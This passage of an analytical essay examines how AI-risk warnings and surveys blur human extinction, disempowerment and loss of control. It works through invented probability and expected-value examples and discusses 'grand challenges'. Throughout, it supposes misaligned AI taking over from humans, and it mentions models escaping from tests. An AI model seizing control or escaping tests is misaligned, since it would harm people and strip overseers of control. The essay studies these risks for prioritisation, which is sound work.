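Some readers questioned whether the change was as large as it looked. Tobias Häberli agreed that it had happened over the previous two years, but thought effective altruists had been unusually preoccupied with extinction just before that. Jordan Arel suggested that people who work on extinction may have stopped calling themselves longtermists, which could shift the priorities of the remaining longtermists without anyone changing their mind. Another reader pointed to the argument that most futures in which humanity survives fall far short of the best ones. Hutchinson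 replied that this argument had been around since the late 2010s, so it explains the change only if more people have recently come across it.

In his reply, MacAskill put the chance of an event by 2100 that prevents Earth-originating life from spreading to other star systems at under 1 per cent, and the chance of one that meaningfully affects the long-term value of that life at over 50 per cent. For the first figure, he assumed that another technological species would probably evolve if a pandemic killed us. A commenter asked whether he had allowed for mirror life, synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The question matters because such organisms might also harm the species that would otherwise replace us.

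The gap between the two estimates doesn't show which event deserves more attention. An event that prevented life from spreading to other stars would lose nearly all of the future's value, while an event that "meaningfully" affects long-term value might change it by 1 per cent, in either direction. A 1 per cent chance of losing everything reduces the future's expected value by 1 per cent, twice as much as a 50 per cent chance of losing a hundredth of that value.

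MacAskill also reported a survey from the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. He asked participants to rank nine areas by where they would put one highly capable person who could work on anything. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. AI's effects on reasoning and coordination tied for third with governance after AGI. Biological risk came fifth, ahead of AI character, AI welfare and rights, acausal trade and space governance.

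Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical of the attendees. The ranking can't show that anyone's priorities have changed, because there is no earlier survey to compare it with. It also doesn't show which dangers the respondents thought were greatest. They were deciding where one additional person should work, so they might have ranked an area low because it already had enough people.

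### The case for warning about extinction

A public warning has to be short, so it has less room for qualifications than longtermists' own rankings of these areas. On 30 May 2023, leading AI scientists and the heads of major AI companies signed a one-sentence statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that the statement was kept short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to holo.mg's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*.

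"Extinction" suits that purpose because everyone knows what it means and few people want it. The EA Forum post *Why say ‘longtermism’ and not just ‘extinction risk’?* gives an example from the economist Tyler Cowen's interview with MacAskill about longtermism. Cowen doubted whether reasoning from consequences still works for extremely large populations, and whether it can account for the value of things like the arts. According to the post, none of these doubts would have come up if MacAskill had just defended reducing extinction risk. A commenter objected that a campaign against extinction alone would leave out futures full of suffering, which could be far worse.

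Carl Shulman raised a different objection in the 2023 discussion of Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*. He observed that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the distant galaxies. Yudkowsky had been saying on podcasts that superintelligence would almost certainly kill us all. Shulman argued that if an AI would probably let people live, this claim would be deceptive rhetoric, because it would frighten people who cared much less about the loss that would actually occur. He compared it to climate activists falsely claiming that missing the next emissions target would soon kill everyone.

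Shulman also had reason to examine the claim with extra care, because Soares said he cares mostly about making the future of the universe wonderful, and telling people they will die is a convenient way to win their support for that aim. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, because he thought every plausible outcome involved something he would plainly count as death. He agreed that he shouldn't say humanity would die if he expected it to survive, confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. He saw no need to mention exotic possibilities such as aliens reviving us, just as people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about lethal dangers without mentioning it.

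This is a fair defence of Soares's sincerity, since someone who expects everyone to die can honestly say so, but it doesn't justify the same warning from people with other expectations. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent, so he could not honestly tell the public that it would certainly kill them. Soares also suspected that people would realise on reflection that they want more than pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones. Even if he is right, a warning should give people accurate information about what they care about now.

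### Levels of doom

One reader of that discussion was surprised that so many participants thought humans might survive a takeover. The reader had assumed nearly everyone in the field expected extinction in more than 90 per cent of cases. The reader no longer knew whether people used "P(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI disaster, to mean the chance of building unaligned AI, of everyone dying, or of any generally bad outcome.

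In 2025, Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, proposed in *Levels of Doom* to distinguish between eutopia, disempowerment and extinction. A future counts as eutopia if biological humans can have the resources and freedom to become much more capable beings, if they choose to, with no fixed limit on how much they can eventually matter. A comfortable life as an AI's ornamental companion would not qualify. The term "disempowerment" causes the most confusion because some people take it to mean extinction, while others, who already feel powerless and fairly content, take it to mean an acceptable future.

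People who don't separate extinction from loss of control can't tell what they disagree about. Suppose Yudkowsky argues that AI will cause extinction, and a critic answers that an AI would be just kind enough to keep a few humans alive. Nesov thinks most of Yudkowsky's reasoning would still show that humans would lose control. If so, the critic has answered the main point only if losing control is tolerable, rather than nearly as bad as extinction.

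Despite this, Nesov wants campaigners who fear extinction to keep using that word. They may prefer "existential risk" because a claim that includes disempowerment is easier to defend, but people who don't mind disempowerment, or who think it unavoidable even in a good future, will see no reason to act on the broader claim. Enthusiasts for superintelligence can also choose a claim that is easier to defend, by talking about abundance when they really want machines to succeed us. Telling them that extinction would be bad won't persuade them if they think it unlikely and irrelevant.

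### The warnings of 2026

By 2026, some prominent public statements had begun to emphasise human control of AI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, describes its aim as keeping humans in charge of AI. Its endorsers include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and campaign groups such as Pause AI. An organisation can support this aim without believing that AI might kill everyone, so the wording can also unite people who disagree about the distant future.

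In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He added that many executives and senior researchers use milder words with the press than in private.

Chivers (2026) reported the response in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. The headline refers to human extinction, but the article quotes Christiano as seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano seems to have meant what he said, since he had distinguished takeover from mass death since at least 2023, although Coxon might say he was softening his language. Someone who read only the headline would think he had warned of extinction, which the quotation doesn't mention.

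In October, scientists including Hinton and Bengio asked for an international body to oversee advanced AI. The request had 400 signatories from 34 countries, according to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), a Russian news report. The signatories also wanted developers to disconnect dangerous models from outside networks during tests, independent experts to supervise the tests, and serious cybersecurity incidents to be recorded in a register. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. According to TVN24, he blamed recent incidents on engineering errors rather than existential threats.

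Someone who agrees with LeCun about the cause could still support every one of these requests, since people also monitor and record engineering failures in aviation. The security experts in Hall's (2026) *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* took a similar view of the extinction warnings. They argued that the incidents already recorded justify tighter oversight, not panic.

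| Warning | Outcome in its wording | Would a permanent AI takeover that spared people count? |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Extinction | No |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | Humans no longer in charge of AI | Yes |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Everyone killed, perhaps by 2030 | No |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Yes |
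| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | AI models escaping from tests | It would begin with such failures, perhaps, but the requests don't depend on it |

A warning that AI might permanently take control from humans, and might kill many or all of them in the process, would answer Shulman's objection and be only a few words longer. It would be less memorable than "extinction", and some of the 2023 signatories might have hesitated to endorse the claim about permanent loss of control.

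### What the surveys asked

Many numerical estimates, like the slogans, combine human extinction with other outcomes. In the best-known survey, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One question was about the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent from 1,321 answers. The mean is much higher because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities.

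Nobody can work out a probability of extinction from these answers, because a researcher who answered 20 per cent might expect an AI to kill everyone or to keep everyone alive under its control. The question also sets no date, so it covers disasters in the distant future as well as in the next decade.

Another question in a 2023 survey was broader still, asking about an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38 per cent of respondents gave this at least a 10 per cent chance. Extinction is only an example here, so a lasting dictatorship could count too. The answers were also conditional on someone building AI that outperforms humans at every task, so a respondent who thinks such AI is unlikely could give a high answer and still not be very worried overall.

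Later writers often leave out these details. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the average estimate from a 2023 survey as a 14.4 per cent "extinction risk" within 100 years, a figure that appears to come from another version of Grace's combined question. It also lists individual estimates, including 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *An International Agreement* quotes Amodei as saying that something might go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which billions of people could survive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* does warn that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or disempowerment. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces a similar list as estimates of human extinction, although the definition in its footnote covers any existentially catastrophic outcome.

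*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked language models Grace's question word for word, requesting a best estimate and a 90 per cent confidence range from each. The models learned from text that includes many human estimates, so their agreement with human experts is weak evidence that the experts are right. Rewording the question to ask about extinction alone would at least show whether the models distinguish it from disempowerment.

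Estimates depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. Attendees at a public event at Harvard who answered an adapted version of the question beforehand gave a mean of 50.5 per cent, about three times the AI researchers' figure. They had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so their answers cannot be taken as the opinion of the general public.

### Survival, capacity and agency

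In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki separate the outcomes along three dimensions: whether humans are biologically alive, whether they have enough organisation and technology for a viable civilisation, and whether they have meaningful influence over its direction. Permanent loss on the first dimension is human extinction, on the second irreversible civilisational collapse, and on the third permanent disempowerment.

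The endpoints can overlap. If everyone dies, humans have also lost their civilisation and their influence, so adding the three probabilities would count the same disaster three times. Multiplying the separate chances of avoiding each endpoint would also be wrong, because a single failure might cause all three. The Sienickis use "civilisation" to mean human civilisation, so if an AI killed everyone and settled the galaxy, they would count a permanent loss of civilisation, while MacAskill would say that Earth-originating civilisation had continued.

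They add the chance of a disaster that begins with a worldwide catastrophe to the chance of one that doesn't. If C is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation and Q is the chance of avoiding every endpoint after C has happened, the total risk is

P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(an endpoint is reached without C).

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, 30 per cent of catastrophes would lead to at least one endpoint, and the chance of gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe is 4 per cent. The total risk of reaching an endpoint is then 3 + 4, or 7 per cent. A survey that asked only about sudden disasters would miss the 4 percentage points from gradual disempowerment, which is more than half the total.

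A conditional probability such as Q can also mislead when people treat it as a target. For example, humanity might face an 8 per cent chance of mild catastrophes, which it would survive intact nine times in ten, and a 2 per cent chance of severe ones, which it would survive intact one time in ten. The risk of reaching an endpoint would be 2.6 per cent, and Q would be 74 per cent. If governments prevented half of the mild catastrophes, the risk would fall to 2.2 per cent, but Q would also fall, to 63 per cent. Humanity would look less able to recover only because the remaining catastrophes would be worse on average. Riché's target, the chance of alignment given that humanity settles space, could mislead in the same way.

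Conditional probabilities are still useful because they show which step people disagree about. The Sienickis recommend studying the probabilities of smaller steps that researchers can observe, such as detecting a specified dangerous behaviour in time and then intervening successfully. Laboratory results for these steps can't establish how often an AI would take over the world, but they can rule out some of the more careless assumptions about it.

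### One set of beliefs, several risks

An invented example shows how much the choice of outcome matters. Suppose an AI takeover has a 20 per cent chance of happening this century and, if it happens, a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that a pandemic has a separate 1 per cent chance of killing everyone before any takeover. The 25 per cent matches the rough total in Greenblatt's 2025 notes, and the other two figures are arbitrary.

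The chance of human extinction is then 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.01, or 6 per cent. The chance that humans lose control to AI is 20 per cent. The chance that Earth-originating civilisation ends is at most 1 per cent, because an AI would carry on after a takeover and another species might evolve after a pandemic. Someone with these beliefs should answer 21 per cent to Grace's question about extinction or permanent disempowerment.

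The 25 per cent is the most disputed of these numbers because it depends on how kind a misaligned AI would be and whether distant civilisations would offer it something in return for sparing us. The table shows the effect of changing this estimate.

| Outcome this century | If a takeover kills everyone 10% of the time | 25% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 3% | 6% | 19% |
| Loss of control to AI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
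| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| End of Earth-originating civilisation | At most 1% | At most 1% | At most 1% |

Two people who agree on how likely AI is to take control could therefore give probabilities of human extinction that differ more than sixfold. If each published a single "P(doom)", readers would probably think they disagreed about how hard it is to align AI.

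An extinction figure alone could also lead a funder to the wrong project. Halving the chance of takeover would reduce the risk of extinction from 6 to 3.5 per cent. Making takeovers less deadly, so that only 10 per cent of them killed everyone, would reduce it to 3 per cent. By this measure the second project is slightly better, although humans would still lose control in a fifth of all futures. A funder who looked only at loss of control would see no benefit in the second project, even though it might save billions of lives.

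Separate probabilities avoid both mistakes, but they don't include deaths short of extinction. One could also report the expected share of people killed, though an average can hide which outcomes people think are likely. In the replies to Hutchinson, a commenter called Linch found a death rate of around 35 per cent implausible for a takeover, and thought that rates under 5 per cent and over 95 per cent were both more likely. A forecast that gives equal chances to death rates of 2 and 98 per cent has an average of 50 per cent, even though it gives that outcome no chance.

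The events can also affect one another. Another commenter, Bella, pointed out that a dictator might give an AI more control to stay in power, which would make it easier for the AI to take over. Work against dictatorship would then also reduce the risk of AI takeover, which a list of separate probabilities wouldn't show.

### From probabilities to priorities

These probabilities don't measure how much each outcome matters, so comparing projects by expected value also requires assigning a value to each future. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, a typical human-directed future 50, an AI-directed future 5 and an empty future 0. The expected value in the example is then 0.79 × 50 + 0.2 × 5, or 40.5.

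| Project | Human extinction | Loss of control to AI | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of takeover | Falls from 6% to 3.5% | Falls from 20% to 10% | 4.5 |
| Make takeovers less deadly | Falls from 6% to 3% | Stays at 20% | About 0 |
| Halve the risk from pandemics | Falls from 6% to 5.5% | Stays at 20% | 0.25 |
| Make human-directed futures a tenth better | Stays at 6% | Stays at 20% | 3.95 |

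The last project changes neither probability, so anyone who only counted catastrophes would overlook it. The main advantage of expected value is that it includes such projects, which is why MacAskill and Assadi separate an action's effect on the chance of catastrophe from its effect on everything else.

The disadvantage is that the result depends heavily on the values assigned to the futures. If an AI-directed future were worth 40 instead of 5, halving the chance of takeover would gain 1 point instead of 4.5, and improving human-directed futures would rank first by a wide margin. No survey or experiment can settle which value is right. An analyst who publishes only the final ranking hides the assumption that produced it.

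Published risk estimates can also cause confusion because they measure different outcomes. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill cites surveys including Grace's as evidence that many people share his view of how likely we are to "survive", by which he means avoiding a near-total loss of value. But Grace asked about extinction and disempowerment. If an AI ruled us and still built a splendid civilisation, that future would count as disempowerment in the survey but as survival in MacAskill's sense.

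People can look for actions that seem worthwhile under many sets of values instead of choosing one. The Sienickis suggest asking which interventions remain effective across a range of plausible conditions, even when nobody can estimate the final probability. In the example, preventing takeover does well whether one counts extinctions, loss of control or long-run value, and its effect on control doesn't depend on whether aliens would trade for our survival. Preventing pandemics does less for the long run if other civilisations would use the resources we leave, but it saves just as many living people. Hutchinson mentions two measures that help against both extinction and concentrated power: pausing AI development to give the world more time to prepare, and protecting whistleblowers at AI companies.

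This method works best when there are enough good options. An action that looks fairly good on every view may not be the best on any of them, and strictly requiring agreement gives whoever holds the most unusual view a veto. The method also doesn't settle how a funder should divide money between two projects that both pass.

### Grand challenges

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi propose replacing existential risks with the broader category of grand challenges. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse had defined the term in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), describing such challenges as forks in the road of human progress. A development is a grand challenge if decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least a thousandth of the difference in value between immediate, painless human extinction and, roughly, a civilisation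 of morally ideal people.

The category includes AI takeover and engineered pandemics. It also includes opportunities, and issues such as the rights of digital beings and the governance of space, which might affect the future without causing a catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi summarise the aim as avoiding harmful lock-ins and improving any others that occur. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapidly accelerating AI progress to make many of these issues urgent at the same time, including some that now sound like science fiction.

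In the example, where the ideal civilisation scores 100 points, the threshold is 0.1 points. Halving the risk from pandemics gains 0.25 points, which meets the threshold. Making human-directed futures 1 per cent better also meets it, with a gain of about 0.4 points, although nobody would call the loss of 1 per cent an existential catastrophe. But removing a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction gains only 0.05 points, which is below the threshold, because the typical future it saves is worth half as much as the ideal one. Removing the natural risk of extinction this century, which Ord puts at one in 10,000, would gain only a twentieth of the threshold.

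Making takeovers less deadly also fails to meet the threshold, however many lives it saves, because people alive today are a tiny part of all the life that might ever exist. The threshold therefore suits longtermists much better than governments, which must answer to people alive now.

A threshold can only determine which issues belong on the list, not how they rank. Nobody can measure a thousandth of the future's value, so people will disagree about which issues pass, much as they disagree about expected value. But the definition requires them to explain how a decision about, say, the ownership of asteroids would still matter in a million years, and how large the effect would be. Space governance came last when MacAskill asked his 16 respondents where to put a talented person, which suggests that an issue can belong on the list without being anyone's first choice.
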